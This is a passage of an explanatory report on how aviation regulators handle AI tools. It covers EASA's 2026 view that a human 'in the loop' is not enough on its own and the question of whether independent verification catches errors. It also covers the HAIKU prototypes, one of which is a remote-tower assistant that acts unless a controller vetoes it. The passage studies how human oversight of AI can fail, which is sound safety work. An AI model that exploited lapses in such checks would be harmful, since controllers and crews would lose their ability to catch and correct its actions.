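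In its September paper, EASA (2026) says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which would have been a useful question to ask about the original MCAS.

The same paper suggests that an organisation may not need special approval for an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is sensible only if the verification works, and it often failed for airline crews and for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. An authority that grants this exemption should therefore ask for measurements of what share of errors the checkers catch, for example from tests with planted errors.

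European researchers have also tried to turn general principles into detailed design requirements. The EUROCONTROL paper lists 165 of them, which the HAIKU research project applied to three prototypes. One prototype directs a startled pilot's attention to the most useful instruments. Another helps a crew choose a new destination when the weather worsens. The design teams found the requirements acceptable, but this does not show that the resulting systems are safer.

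The third prototype, an assistant for air traffic controllers in remote towers, can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. Silence therefore counts as consent, the opposite of the safe default in the worked example. This can be reasonable for repetitive tasks where a controller can quickly correct mistakes. For actions that are hard to reverse, this design would be safe only if controllers reliably noticed the bad ones in time to veto them, which the designers would have to measure.

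Regulators have made less progress on large language models, the technology behind most AI agents. In September 2026, EASA still listed them among the emerging technologies it planned to discuss with the industry.
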